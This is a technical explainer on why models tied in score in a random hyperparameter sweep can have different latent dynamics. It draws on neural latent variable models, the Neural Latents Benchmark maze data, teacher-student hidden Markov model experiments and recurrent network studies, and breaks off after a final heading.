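# Choosing a model to interpret when a random hyperparameter sweep yields many with the same score

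## What a random sweep produces and how its models are scored

A random hyperparameter sweep is a common way to fit a neural network when nobody knows which training settings will work. The researcher trains many versions of the network, each with randomly drawn settings, scores them on data kept out of training, and keeps the best. This is usually enough for prediction, but not for learning from the winning network's internal workings, because dozens of networks in the same sweep may score almost as well while their internal states evolve differently. Neuroscientists have studied this problem most closely, in models that infer the hidden state of a brain circuit from recordings of its neurons. It also occurs in networks trained on artificial tasks and in language models.

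### Weights, hyperparameters and seeds

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps so that the network's output fits the data better. Hyperparameters are settings the researcher chooses before training, such as the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights), the number of hidden dimensions, and the strength of regularisation (penalties or added noise that keep the network from memorising its training data). The seed is a number that determines the random parts of a training run, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Two runs with the same hyperparameters but different seeds end with different weights and usually slightly different scores.

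In a random sweep, the researcher chooses a range for each hyperparameter, draws a random value from each range, trains a model with those values, and repeats. Pei, Ye and colleagues (2021) ran a small sweep for one of their baseline models in *Neural Latents Benchmark '21*. They drew 20 combinations of three hyperparameters and trained a model with each on a sample of the data. They then retrained models with the three best combinations on all the data, each for two lengths of time, and kept the best of the six resulting models.

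A random sweep produces a table in which each row lists a trained model, its hyperparameters and seed, and its score. Sorting by score ranks the models but doesn't show whether the first and the tenth learned the same internal solution. Random draws also produce models whose hyperparameters differ in ways that barely affect the score, which is useful later for finding models that tie.

### Latent variable models of neural recordings

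Electrode arrays in the cortex can record the spikes (electrical pulses) of a hundred or more neurons at once. The data from one trial form a grid $X$ of spike counts, with a row for each of $T$ time bins and a column for each of $N$ neurons. The counts are noisy, so the same neuron will fire differently when an animal repeats a movement. A latent variable model explains the counts by a hidden state that changes over time and usually has fewer dimensions than there are neurons. Each neuron's firing rate depends on that state, and the spikes are random draws at that rate. These models can smooth out noise, but the survey *Machine Learning Methods for Studying Latent Neural Activity Dynamics* (Kong, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the main goal as reverse-engineering the dynamical rules by which biological networks process information.

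The hidden states that a model infers are its latents, written $Z$. Dabholkar and Barak (2024), in *When predict can also explain*, split every such model into two parts. The encoder $f$ maps the recorded activity to latents, and the decoder $g$ maps latents to predicted firing rates $R$:

$$Z_t = f(X_{\text{in}};\, t), \qquad R_t = g(Z_t)$$

The encoder infers the state at time $t$ from the whole trial, while the decoder uses only that state. Where to divide a deep network into encoder and decoder is partly a matter of choice. Dabholkar and Barak take the final readout layer as $g$ and everything before it as $f$, and call the choice of layer arbitrary.

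### LFADS and STNDT

One of the two architectures that recur in this work is Latent Factor Analysis via Dynamical Systems, which Sussillo, Abbott and colleagues introduced in *LFADS* (2016). It is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a probability distribution over a few hidden quantities and rebuilds the input from a sample of them. LFADS assumes that a dynamical system produced the spikes. *BrainWideBench* (2026), a benchmark for recordings from many brain regions, describes the steps. A recurrent network, which updates an internal state as it moves along a sequence, runs over the trial in both directions and gives a distribution over the system's initial condition. A second encoder feeds a controller, which infers time-varying inputs to account for activity the system could not have produced by itself. The generator, another recurrent network, starts from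 the sampled initial condition and runs forward under those inputs. A projection reduces its state to a small set of factors, and a linear readout converts the factors into the log of each neuron's firing rate. The training objective favours accurate rates and penalises initial conditions and inputs that stray from simple prior distributions.

Those penalties need tuning, which was hard for some years. An autoencoder can reconstruct its input very well by passing each spike straight from input to output, with no dynamics in between. Keshtkaran and Pandarinath (2019), in *Enabling hyperparameter optimization in sequential autoencoders for spiking neural data*, found that models of this family overfit in a way that standard validation could not detect, so an ordinary search could not reliably find good settings. One of their remedies, coordinated dropout, corrupts a random subset of the input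 entries and scores the reconstruction only on those. Large searches then became practical, and on recordings from motor cortex they helped the models perform well when data were scarce. *BrainWideBench* now tunes six kinds of regularisation setting for each recording session and task. The ranges can be very wide. In the LFADS search documented in *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioural and neural analysis*, the learning rate could start anywhere from 0.00001 to 0.005, and two of the weight penalties could each vary ten-thousandfold.

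STNDT, the Spatiotemporal Neural Data Transformer, is a transformer with no generator or explicit rule for how the state moves. A transformer computes each output as a weighted mixture of its inputs, using weights, called attention, that it computes from the data. The earlier Neural Data Transformer (NDT) applied attention across time bins. *STNDT* (Le and Shlizerman, 2022) added a second attention block across neurons and multiplied the first block's output by the second block's weights. The network was trained to predict firing rates at randomly hidden entries of the spike grid. A further term in the training loss made the predictions for two corrupted copies of the same trial more similar.

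Le and Shlizerman compared 120 STNDT models and found that the training loss on hidden entries was a poor guide to the benchmark score, so they had to train many models and score each one. Dabholkar and Barak ran their random sweeps with *lfads-torch*, Sedler and Pandarinath's implementation of LFADS (2023), and with the STNDT code. They call the random sweep an integral part of training both architectures, but not every search is random. Le and Shlizerman used a Bayesian search, in which earlier scores guided the choice of the next settings.

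### The Neural Latents Benchmark and its maze recording

Researchers used to test such models on different recordings with different measures, which made the results hard to compare. Pei and colleagues therefore assembled the Neural Latents Benchmark, with four main recordings from motor, sensory and cognitive areas of monkeys' brains. The maze dataset matters most here. They expected it to serve as a "neuroscience MNIST", after the set of handwritten digits on which people try out image classifiers.

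In the maze task, a monkey sees a target on a screen, waits for a go signal, and reaches to the target around virtual barriers. The dataset contains 2,869 trials from one session, spanning 108 arrangements of targets and barriers, with recordings from 182 neurons in the primary motor and dorsal premotor cortex. Each trial runs from 250 milliseconds before the movement starts to 450 milliseconds after. The recording is a natural test for models of dynamics because the neural activity at the start of a trial largely determines what follows, since the monkey has had time to plan and nothing unexpected happens during the reach.

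Pei and colleagues randomly selected a quarter of the neurons (45) as held-out and used the other 137 as held-in. (Dabholkar and Barak's table gives 55 and 127 for the same recording, which looks like a mistake.) They also reserved 574 trials for testing. During training, a model receives the activity of both groups. On the test trials, it receives only the held-in neurons' activity and has to predict the firing rates of the held-out neurons.

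### Co-smoothing

The score for that prediction is co-smoothing. It compares the model with a very simple rival that gives each held-out neuron its mean rate at every moment:

$$Q = \frac{1}{n_{sp}\,\log 2}\Big(\mathcal{L}(R;\,X) - \mathcal{L}(\bar r;\,X)\Big)$$

Here $X$ is the held-out spike counts, $R$ the predicted rates, $\bar r$ the mean rate, and $n_{sp}$ the number of spikes. $\mathcal{L}$ is the Poisson log-likelihood, the log of the probability of the observed counts given the rates. For one bin with count $x$ and rate $r$ it equals $x\log r - r - \log x!$, and the $\log x!$ term cancels in the subtraction. Dividing by $\log 2$ converts the gain to bits, and dividing by $n_{sp}$ gives bits per spike.

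Suppose a neuron fires 0, 1, 3 and 0 spikes in four bins, and a model predicts rates of 0.5, 1, 2 and 0.5. The neuron's mean rate is 1 spike per bin.

| Bin | Spikes | Predicted rate | Model's term, $x\log r - r$ | Mean rate's term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.500 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −1.000 | −1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.079 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.500 | −1 |
| Sum | 4 | 4 | −1.921 | −4 |

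The gain is $3\log 2$, or about 2.079. Dividing by $4\log 2$ gives 0.75 bits per spike. A score of zero would mean no improvement on the flat mean. A model that put its high rate in the first bin instead (2, 1, 0.5, 0.5) would score −0.75.

Real scores are lower. On the maze data, Pei and colleagues report 0.211 for smoothing the spikes, 0.329 for NDT and 0.346 for AutoLFADS, an automated version of LFADS. The scores for the two deep networks each have a standard error of 0.005 over three seeds, so randomness in training changes the score by several thousandths.

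Pei and colleagues made co-smoothing the benchmark's main score because it needs only neural activity, not measurements of behaviour, and so applies to any brain region or task. It also picks up differences between models that behavioural decoding misses. The team trained 20 LFADS and 20 NDT models with random hyperparameters and decoded the monkey's hand velocity from each model's predicted rates. Accuracy easily reached a ceiling of about 0.9, but models at that ceiling still varied widely in co-smoothing. On another recording, in which a monkey reproduces time intervals, random LFADS searches produced models with near-perfect behavioural scores but terrible co-smoothing. This exposed a flaw in the behavioural score. Every trial window ended exactly at the monkey's response, so a model could output the same rates on every trial and still score well. The team shifted the windows by random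 amounts and replaced the recording.

The Neural Latents Benchmark site stopped taking submissions as of January 2026, after hundreds of entries over more than four years, but researchers still use its recordings and quote its scores. Some papers use the scores to rank models. *GRAFT* (2026), which presents another transformer, reports 0.3742 on the maze data for a single model and 0.3866 for an ensemble, the best co-smoothing among published results and just ahead of Le and Shlizerman's ensemble at 0.3862. Others compare how well different kinds of model suit different kinds of data. In *Computation-Aware Kalman Filtering with Model Selection for Neural Dynamics*, Huml, Wenger and Cunningham (2026) ran their linear method on all four recordings and found that it scored far below LFADS on the maze, 0.1859 against 0.3324. (The LFADS figure is probably a misprint for 0.3364, since the other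 two numbers in that column exactly match Le and Shlizerman's AutoLFADS entry.) *UniBCI* (2026) uses the maze recording to test the decoding of hand velocity instead of co-smoothing, and *The Von-Neumann State-Space Transformer for neural decoding* (2026) reports behavioural decoding on three of the benchmark's recordings. *Identifying Latent Neural Dynamics with Recognition-Parametrised Gaussian Process Dynamical Systems* (2026) is closest to the concern here, because it aims to recover the dynamics themselves. Besides using the official split, it holds out 10 of the 108 reach conditions to test whether a model generalises to movements it wasn't trained on.

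### From the top score to an interpretation

The usual next step is to study the latents of the top-scoring model. *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics* does this with AutoLFADS, fitted to each day's recording from each animal. AutoLFADS trains many LFADS models in parallel, ranks them at intervals on held-out data, and replaces weak ones with slightly altered copies of strong ones, so the surviving models are related rather than independent draws. The paper then uses the inferred trajectories to study how single rewards change an animal's estimate of value.

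Le and Shlizerman used STNDT's attention weights on the maze data to identify a small, consistent subset of neurons. Deleting those neurons from the input hurt performance much more than deleting random ones. It also hurt a separately trained NDT, which has no attention across neurons. This is decent evidence that the neurons matter beyond one trained network, but it concerns the model's inputs and doesn't show how its latents evolve.

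The practice rests on the assumption that a model which predicts held-out activity well must have found the true latents. Dabholkar and Barak, who propose a second score based on refitting the decoder with few trials, cite fifteen works that they take to rely on this assumption, including those by Pei and colleagues and by Le and Shlizerman. The assumption has some basis, because the encoder has no access to the held-out neurons on test trials, so a good prediction must rest on something the two groups of neurons share.

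Pei and colleagues were more careful than the citation suggests. They wrote that different assumptions can lead to different model structures that all seem correct, and they left measures of how interpretable the latents are to future work. They chose co-smoothing partly because it can score models of almost any form. But it has this generality because its formula compares predicted rates with spikes and does not include $Z$. Two of the LFADS models in Dabholkar and Barak's sweep scored 0.3647 and 0.3643. An analyst choosing between them by score would interpret the first and discard the second because of a difference of 0.0004 bits per spike.

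## Why models with equal scores can have different internal dynamics

Co-smoothing scores only the composed map $g \circ f$ from spikes to predicted rates, not the latents in between. Two models with different encoders can therefore predict the same rates on every trial if each decoder compensates for its own encoder. Their scores would then be equal no matter how many test trials were used.

Some of these differences are only changes of coordinates, like measuring a position from a different corner of a room, and are harmless for most purposes. Extraneous dynamics are more serious. Dabholkar and Barak use this term for features and temporal structure in a model's latents that are absent from the system that generated the data. An analyst who mistakes them for real dynamics will describe a process that did not occur in the brain.

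### A rotation and an unused dimension

Suppose the latents of model A go round a circle in four time bins, and its decoder computes one neuron's rate as $2 + z_1 + 0.5z_2$. Model B's latents follow the same circle rotated by 90 degrees, and its decoder computes the rate as $2 - 0.5z_1 + z_2$. Model C has the same two coordinates and decoder as A, plus a third coordinate with a decoder weight of zero.

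| Time bin | A's latents | B's latents | C's latents | Rate in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1, −3) | 2.5 |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | (−1, 0, 3) | 1 |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (1, 0) | (0, −1, −3) | 1.5 |

Model B is an instance of a general rule. For any invertible matrix $Q$, a model can replace its latents $z$ with $Qz$ and keep its predictions, provided the decoder undoes the change:

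$$z' = Qz, \qquad g'(z') = g(Q^{-1}z') = g(z)$$

An analyst of B would still find a cycle that takes four bins. If the latents follow a linear rule $z_{t+1} = Fz_t$, the rule in the new coordinates is $QFQ^{-1}$, which has the same eigenvalues, so the rates of growth, decay and rotation stay the same. But individual axes change meaning, so $z_1$ in model A is not the same variable as $z_1$ in model B. If $Q$ stretches as well as rotates, distances between states also change. So a change of coordinates is harmless only for conclusions that do not depend on the choice of axes or scale.

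Model C is misleading. Its third coordinate accounts for 90% of the variance in its latents. People usually plot latents along the directions with the most variance, so they would mainly see a two-bin oscillation that affects no neuron's predicted rate. The oscillation could have the opposite sign (−3, 3, −3, 3) on another trial with the same rates.

Regression can distinguish the two cases. One can compute A's latents exactly from B's, and B's from A's. One can also compute A's from C's by dropping the third coordinate. But if the sign of that coordinate varies from trial to trial, no function of A's latents will recover it, so decoding from A to C fails.

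Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out exactly how much freedom there is in linear networks with one hidden layer. In every such network that fits its training data as well as possible, the hidden activity $H$ is a sum of two terms:

$$H = Q\sqrt{S}\,V^{\top}X + \Gamma P_i X$$

Here $X$ contains the inputs. $V^{\top}$ selects the input directions that matter for the task, $\sqrt{S}$ scales them, and $Q$ is any matrix that keeps them distinct, so the first term is fixed up to a choice of coordinates. $P_i$ selects directions that vary in the data but are irrelevant to the task, and $\Gamma$ sets how they appear in the hidden layer. $\Gamma$ is almost arbitrary. The irrelevant activity can even overlap the relevant activity, as long as enough of it lies outside the overlap for the output weights to subtract it. To illustrate this freedom, Braun and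 colleagues chose an optimal network whose hidden activity forms the shape of an elephant.

Braun and colleagues also proved that minimising the error on a second, unseen dataset doesn't remove this freedom. Held-out data usually guard against overfitting, but unused hidden activity isn't overfitting because it doesn't affect any prediction. When they used regression to predict one network's hidden activity from another's, they found the same asymmetry as between A and C. Among networks computing the same function, predictions were worst when the source had only task-relevant activity and the target had more.

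### The teacher, the students and the two errors

Such solutions exist, but ordinary training may not find them. Checking whether it does requires data whose true latents are known, so Dabholkar and Barak generated synthetic spikes from one hidden Markov model, the teacher, and trained other hidden Markov models, the students, on those spikes.

A hidden Markov model is in one of $M$ states in each time bin, and an observer sees only the spikes. Three sets of probabilities define it:

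$$\pi_m = p(z_0 = m), \qquad A_{m,l} = p(z_{t+1} = l \mid z_t = m), \qquad B_{m,n} = p(x_{n,t} = 1 \mid z_t = m)$$

The initial distribution $\pi$ gives the probability of starting a trial in each state. The transition matrix $A$ gives the probability of moving from state $m$ to state $l$ in the next bin. The emission matrix $B$ gives the probability that neuron $n$ fires when the model is in state $m$.

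The same model can generate data or infer latents. For inference, a standard procedure called the forward-backward algorithm takes the held-in neurons' spikes over the whole trial and computes the exact probability $\xi_{t,m}$ that the model was in state $m$ at time $t$. These probabilities are the latents. The decoder averages the emission probabilities, weighted by how likely each state is:

$$R_{n,t} = \sum_m B_{m,n}\,\xi_{t,m}$$

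The teacher had four states in a noisy cycle. Dabholkar and Barak gave each step along the cycle a weight of 1, added 0.01 to every possible transition, and rescaled each row to sum to one. The teacher moved to the next state in the cycle with probability $1.01/1.04$, or about 97%, and stayed put or jumped to either of the other two states with probability just under 1% each. About three quarters of the ten-bin trials followed the cycle throughout. Each trial was equally likely to start in any of the four states. The emission probabilities were random numbers between 0 and 1 that stayed the same throughout.

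They drew 2,000 training trials and 100 test trials from this teacher, with 20 held-in and 50 held-out neurons. They then trained 400 students with 4 to 15 states. Hidden Markov models are traditionally fitted with an algorithm called expectation maximisation. They used gradient descent instead, because that is how people train deep networks. All 400 students scored well on co-smoothing, and those with more states tended to score higher.

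They then measured how well each student's latents predicted the teacher's, and how well the teacher's predicted the student's. The cross-decoding error $\mathcal{D}_{u \to v}$ is the error left after a regression predicts model $v$'s latents from model $u$'s. Because the latents here are probabilities, they used a logistic regression and measured the error as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they match.

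The error from student to teacher, $\mathcal{D}_{S \to T}$, varied little and was lower in students with higher co-smoothing. The error from teacher to student, $\mathcal{D}_{T \to S}$, varied widely and had little correlation with co-smoothing. Co-smoothing was therefore a good indicator of whether a student had the teacher's states, but a poor indicator of whether it also had other states.

In their summary for general readers, Dabholkar and Barak write that high-scoring models "always contain the truth" but may also contain made-up features. The first claim needs a qualification, because only latents that affect the held-out neurons can improve the score. In this experiment, each of the teacher's four states has its own random firing probabilities for 50 held-out neurons, so a student that confused two states would predict badly. But if two states in a real circuit drove all the recorded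 neurons in the same way and led to the same later activity, a model could merge them without lowering its score. A low score also doesn't prove that the latents are wrong. Dabholkar and Barak cite earlier work on chaotic systems in which models with good latents predicted poorly.

### How duplicate states keep the score high

Dabholkar and Barak drew two of the students as graphs, with circles for states and arrows for transitions, sized by how much traffic each carried. They labelled a 10-state student "good" and an 8-state student "bad".

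The good student contains the teacher's four-state cycle. Its initial distribution starts every trial on that cycle, and it rarely enters its six spare states, so an analyst who looked at which states the model occupies most would see the teacher's cycle.

The bad student contains the same cycle, but its initial distribution doesn't match the cycle. Some trials start on a side branch before joining the cycle, and some paths leave it. An analyst would see a circuit with more stages than the real one. Counting states would not have helped in choosing between the two students, because the good student has more states.

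The bad student could still predict well because its extra states had emission probabilities consistent with the teacher's states. Suppose a neuron fires with probability 0.8 in state 1 and 0.2 in state 2, and the held-in spikes make state 1 90% likely. The teacher predicts

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$$

Now give a student two copies of state 1, both with the emission probability 0.8, and let it divide the 90% between them as 30% and 60%. Its prediction is

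$$0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$$

Any other division gives the same number, as long as the total for the two copies stays at 90%, which also restricts the transitions. It is enough that all copies of a state have the same emission probabilities and the same total probability of moving to the copies of each other state, and that the copies of each state together have the right initial probability. A student can divide these totals among the copies in any way, so it can have internal dynamics of its own.

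A simplified version of the bad student meets these conditions exactly. It has the teacher's states 1 to 4 plus a copy of each, 1′ to 4′. Every trial starts in one of the copies, with probability 1/4 each. From 1′ the student moves to 2 with probability 97%, and to 1, 3 or 4 with just under 1% each. The other copies follow the same pattern, and the student never returns to a copy. This eight-state model gives every possible pattern of spikes exactly the same probability as the teacher, so its training loss and co-smoothing score are also the same. But its graph shows four starting states that feed into a cycle, and a neuroscientist could easily mistake them for a preparatory phase before the cycle.

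The two cross-decoding errors would differ as they do in the experiment. A regression can decode the teacher's state from the student's by treating 1 and 1′ as the same state, but it can't decode from the teacher's latents whether the student is in 1 or 1′, because the teacher has one state for both.

Merging such copies would not lower the loss, so gradient descent is not driven to remove them. The arrangement a run ends in then depends on where it started and the path training took. Larger students tend to score higher, which makes the problem slightly worse because picking the top score tends to select a student with room for duplicates. A student with that room does not necessarily use it, however, as the 10-state student shows.

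### Continuous latents and a harder test

In a hidden Markov model the states are discrete, and duplicating one is easy. Dabholkar and Barak repeated the experiment with linear Gaussian state space models, whose latents move through a continuous space:

$$z_t = Fz_{t-1} + b + \text{noise}, \qquad x_t = Hz_t + c + \text{noise}$$

The teacher had four latent dimensions and random parameters. It generated 20 training trials and 500 test trials, with 5 held-in and 30 held-out channels. The students started from random parameters and inferred their latents by Kalman smoothing, which does for these models what the forward-backward algorithm does for hidden Markov models. Linear regression between teacher and student latents measured the match in each direction. The error was $1 - R^2$, where $R^2$ is the share of the target's variance that the regression explains. The score was the log-likelihood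 of the test data instead of co-smoothing.

Among students with a high log-likelihood, the student-to-teacher error was again closely related to the score, but the teacher-to-student error was not. Linear regression accounts for any change of coordinates of the form $z' = Qz$, so a rotation or a stretch can't explain the remaining errors. But the training set was very small, and some of the mismatch may come from students that estimated their parameters badly.

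Making the prediction task harder did not help co-smoothing separate good students from bad ones among the hidden Markov models. Dabholkar and Barak tried two harder versions, in case the students all scored near the top because the test was too easy. One doubled the number of held-out neurons from 50 to 100. The other cut the held-in and held-out groups to five neurons each, which leaves the encoder much less evidence about the state, and scores fell. Few-shot co-smoothing, which refits the decoder on a handful of trials, still separated good students from bad ones in both versions.

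The eight-state example shows why a harder test of the same kind should fail to detect extraneous dynamics. That model agrees with the teacher on the probability of every spike pattern in every neuron, so the two make identical predictions whichever neurons the encoder receives and whichever it has to predict. Making the task harder lowers both scores equally. Real students match the teacher only approximately, so a hard enough test might detect small differences between them. But those differences would reflect prediction errors, and a student can have extraneous dynamics without making such errors.

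### How far the toy results reach

One counterexample is enough to show that a high score doesn't guarantee correct latents. Hidden Markov models are a good place to look for one because a diagram can show every state and transition, and because the teacher and student are the same class of model, so their latents can be compared directly. Hidden Markov models also describe real recordings to some extent. On the maze data, they reach a co-smoothing score of 0.29, compared with 0.24 for Gaussian-process factor analysis, an older method that assumes smooth latents, and 0.35 for LFADS.

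The toy experiments can't show how common or how large extraneous dynamics are in deep networks. They also make the problem look easier to fix than it is. A four-state student is too small to contain duplicates, so one could choose the smallest model at which the score levels off. Dabholkar and Barak say that this would seem to work in a similar experiment with recurrent networks, but that it fails on real data.

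Nobody has a full description of the possible solutions for nonlinear networks, so Braun and colleagues used changes known to preserve the exact output of a ReLU network (one whose neurons output zero whenever their input is negative). One change inserts neurons with arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, like model C's third coordinate. Another duplicates a neuron and halves the outgoing weights of both copies, much like a duplicated state. Both work in a network with 1,024 hidden neurons that classifies handwritten digits. In a looser test, they reshaped the hidden activity for 1,024 training images to resemble a picture of two elephants, while the predicted digit stayed the same for every image in the training set.

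So nonlinear networks have this freedom too. But Braun and colleagues made these networks by altering trained ones, whose hidden activity was originally organised by digit. They suggest that training may favour such compact solutions because noise in the weights affects them less. In their tests, random noise in the weights raised the error faster in networks with inserted or duplicated neurons than in the originals. A deep network might therefore avoid much of the extraneous structure that the mathematics allows. How much it avoids could depend on hyperparameters that random sweeps vary, such as regularisation strength.

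Dabholkar and Barak's student networks are better evidence about what training does, because nobody altered them after training. The bad student developed its side branch through gradient descent on an ordinary loss. The published version of their study also includes 30 autoencoders, closer to LFADS in design, that were trained on the activity of a recurrent network and showed the same asymmetry. *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit* (Versteeg, McCart and colleagues, 2026) provides simulated datasets and quality measures for further work of this kind.

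The claim that a high-scoring model contains the true latents is harder to apply to real recordings. In the toy experiments, the teacher was a model of the same class as the students, so a perfect student was possible, and the teacher's own score showed the highest a student could reach. Nobody knows the equivalent score for the maze data, and no one expects the motor cortex to be an LFADS network. The best models of a recording may all lack some of the true dynamics. Dabholkar and Barak rely on the claim when they compare models of real recordings with one another without a teacher, but that comparison can't reveal anything that all the models have missed.

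## Designing the sweep so that the sources of difference can be separated

When a recording comes from a real brain, the true latents are unknown, so an analyst can judge a model's latents only by comparing them with those of other models. In an ordinary random sweep, every run has its own hyperparameters and its own seed, so if two models have equal scores but different latents, either the hyperparameters or the seed could be the cause. Training several seeds at each setting (combination of hyperparameter values) separates the two. But it leaves fewer runs for trying other settings, so it helps to know first why different settings give the same score and what can change a network's dynamics without changing its score.

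### Why so many models tie

The standard case for random sweeps comes from Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*. The usual alternative was a grid, which tries every combination of a few values of each hyperparameter. They argued that grids waste runs because the score has a low effective dimension, meaning that only a few of the hyperparameters make much difference to it. With two hyperparameters, of which only the first matters, the validation score $\Psi$ is roughly

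$$\Psi(\lambda_1, \lambda_2) \approx g(\lambda_1)$$

A three-by-three grid spends nine runs on three values of $\lambda_1$, while nine random draws test nine values.

Bergstra and Bengio checked this on small neural networks that classified images, using eight datasets and seven hyperparameters. They fitted a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model, to predict the score from the settings. The fit gives each hyperparameter a length scale, which is roughly how far it has to move before the score changes much. Between one and four of the seven mattered, depending on the dataset. The learning rate mattered on all eight datasets, the penalty on large weights on two, and the number of hidden units on one other.

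Many models tie because, once the learning rate and perhaps one or two other hyperparameters are in a good range, the rest can take almost any value. On plain handwritten digits, searches of four or eight draws often found the same best accuracy as much larger ones. Bergstra and Bengio inferred that between an eighth and a quarter of the search space gave the best performance. On that estimate, 25 to 50 models in a sweep of 200 on that dataset would reach the best performance. Harder datasets had smaller good regions, and the best accuracy from 16 or 32 draws still varied considerably between searches.

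Random draws spread the tied models over the full range of every hyperparameter that doesn't affect the score. But Bergstra and Bengio measured only accuracy, and a hyperparameter unimportant for accuracy may still affect the latents.

### Learning rate and two ways of keeping time

Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, found a training setting that changes the mechanism a recurrent neural network (RNN) uses. They began with a simple task in which the network has to keep its output at zero during a delay and then switch it to one for a response period.

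The networks solved the task in two ways. Some formed a slow-point manifold, a region where the state barely moves, and took the whole delay to pass through it. Others formed a limit cycle, a closed loop that the state travels around, timed to reach the response region when the delay ends. During the trial, both mechanisms make neurons fire in sequence and produce the right output. After the trial, a network with a limit cycle repeats the sequence, while a network with slow points settles into constant activity.

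With the delay fixed, low learning rates led to slow points, higher ones to limit cycles, and the highest to failure. Kurtkaya and colleagues explain this with two toy models, in which training adjusts a single number $r$ that controls the timing:

$$\text{slow point: } \dot{x} = x^2 + r \qquad\qquad \text{limit cycle: } x(t) = \sin(2\pi r t)$$

The slow-point model starts at $x = 0$ and responds when $x$ reaches infinity, after a time $\pi/(2\sqrt{r})$. The limit-cycle model responds when $x$ turns negative, after half a period, $1/(2r)$. For a delay of length $T$, the best values of $r$ are therefore $\pi^2/(4T^2)$ and $1/(2T)$, respectively.

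In both models the training loss has a sharp kink at the best value, so the slope stays steep right up to it. A gradient step from there moves $r$ by the learning rate times the slope. If the step is too long, $r$ lands in a flat region where the gradient is zero and learning stops. The highest workable learning rate is the distance to the flat region divided by the slope. When the response period is as long as the delay, this gives

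$$\alpha_{\text{slow}} = \frac{3\pi^2/(16T^2)}{2T^2/\pi^2} = \frac{3\pi^4}{32}\,T^{-4}, \qquad \alpha_{\text{cycle}} = \frac{1/(4T)}{6T} = \frac{1}{24}\,T^{-2}$$

Doubling the delay cuts the highest workable learning rate by a factor of 16 for slow points but only 4 for limit cycles. The two maximum rates are equal at a delay of about 15 time constants, and at longer delays the maximum is higher for limit cycles. That crossing point is specific to the toy models, but the prediction that long delays and high learning rates favour limit cycles is more general.

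Kurtkaya and colleagues then trained more than 35,000 RNNs, mostly on a task where the network sees one of two cues, waits, and responds on the matching output. Longer delays again produced more limit cycles, and slow points appeared at shorter delays. When the output also had to return to zero after the response, every network that learned the task used limit cycles. So a small change in what the training data cover can also determine which mechanism a network learns.

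To sort so many networks, they first counted each one as trained if its accuracy and its average confidence in the right answer were both at least 0.8 over the last 100 epochs. They then ran each trained network past the end of the trial and measured the standard deviation of its firing rates over a stretch as long as the trial. They classified the network as having a limit cycle if this value was 0.1 or more, and a slow point if it was lower. One could do something similar with LFADS, whose generator can keep running with its inputs set to zero, but not with STNDT, which has no generator.

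The 0.8 threshold is loose, so the two groups were not tied to within a few thousandths of a bit. A model of a recording also has to match the activity of many neurons, which constrains it more than matching one or two outputs does. Still, the LFADS search described earlier drew its starting learning rate from a 500-fold range, and learning rate is the setting that mattered here.

### Different solutions from the same settings

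Fixing everything except the seed, including the learning rate, would not make the solutions agree. Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, began with a network of two neurons and four weights. Its state starts at (1, 0) and has to be at (0, 1) ten time units later. They trained 10,000 copies from random initial weights. Some settled at a fixed point near the target, some went round a limit cycle that passes near it, and some passed through the target and then decayed. Some of the solutions lie on one continuous surface in the space of weights. Others are in separate regions that gradient descent can't easily leave, so the initial weights largely determine which solution training reaches.

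Turner and colleagues then trained 400 larger networks on each of three tasks from neuroscience. In one task, the network receives two pulses, 20 to 50 steps apart, and has to produce a third after the same interval. Some networks followed a single path through their state space to time both intervals, while others used a different region for each. The researchers simulated every network for much longer than a trial and compressed its behaviour into a small graph of states and transitions. Four graphs accounted for 93% of the networks.

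The differences were clearest outside the training range. If the second pulse came too late, some networks produced the third pulse before the second arrived. A classifier could partly predict a network's graph from its activity on ordinary trials, but it mixed up two types that differed mainly in what happened after the response.

Turner and colleagues attribute this diversity to the random initial weights, but their 400 networks came in four sizes, from 20 to 50 units, so the 93% figure may also reflect differences in size. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026) kept the settings the same and varied the seed, though they trained only 20 networks. Each network learned to switch between four rhythms on command. In every network, a separate group of neurons produced the slowest rhythm, but the networks differed in how the three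 faster rhythms shared neurons and in the mechanism for switching between a given pair of rhythms. An analyst with only one of these networks could not have known which of its features were typical.

### Architecture and the choice of measure

The closest precedent for crossing settings with seeds is *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* by Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019). They combined four recurrent architectures, two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of weight penalty into 96 configurations. For each configuration, a random search chose the learning-rate schedule, momentum and limit on gradient size. They trained every configuration with 30 seeds, for a total of 2,880 networks per task.

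They compared the networks in two ways. The first, a geometric comparison, measured how well a linear transformation could align the networks' activity. By this measure, networks clustered by architecture and activation function on all three tasks, and on one task untrained networks could resemble a trained network more than two trained networks with different activation functions resembled each other.

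The second comparison used fixed points, the states at which a network stops changing, and the paths between them. In one task, the network remembers three binary inputs using eight stable fixed points, one for each combination. Maheswaranathan and colleagues started each network near each of its fixed points 100 times, recorded where it ended up, and turned the results into a graph. These graphs varied much less across architectures than the geometry did. But on a task that required adding up a noisy input, the fixed points still clustered by activation function, and the more complex architectures used many dimensions for a computation that the simplest one did in one.

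This looks like the opposite of what Turner and colleagues found, and they suggest that the difference comes from the tasks. Maheswaranathan and colleagues used tasks that require an informative output at every moment, whereas Turner and colleagues used tasks that require one only at the end of the trial, which leaves the network free until then. In support of this explanation, they found that networks differed only in degree on the task of adding up a noisy input.

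Two choices in the 2019 design also favour agreement. The study kept only the best learning rate for each configuration, so the comparison couldn't reveal an effect like the one Kurtkaya and colleagues found. For the graph comparison, it dropped networks with an unusual number of fixed points, which were less than 10% of the total but probably the most different. Whether tied models "agree" therefore depends partly on the measure, which is best chosen before looking at the results.

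### What makes seeds agree

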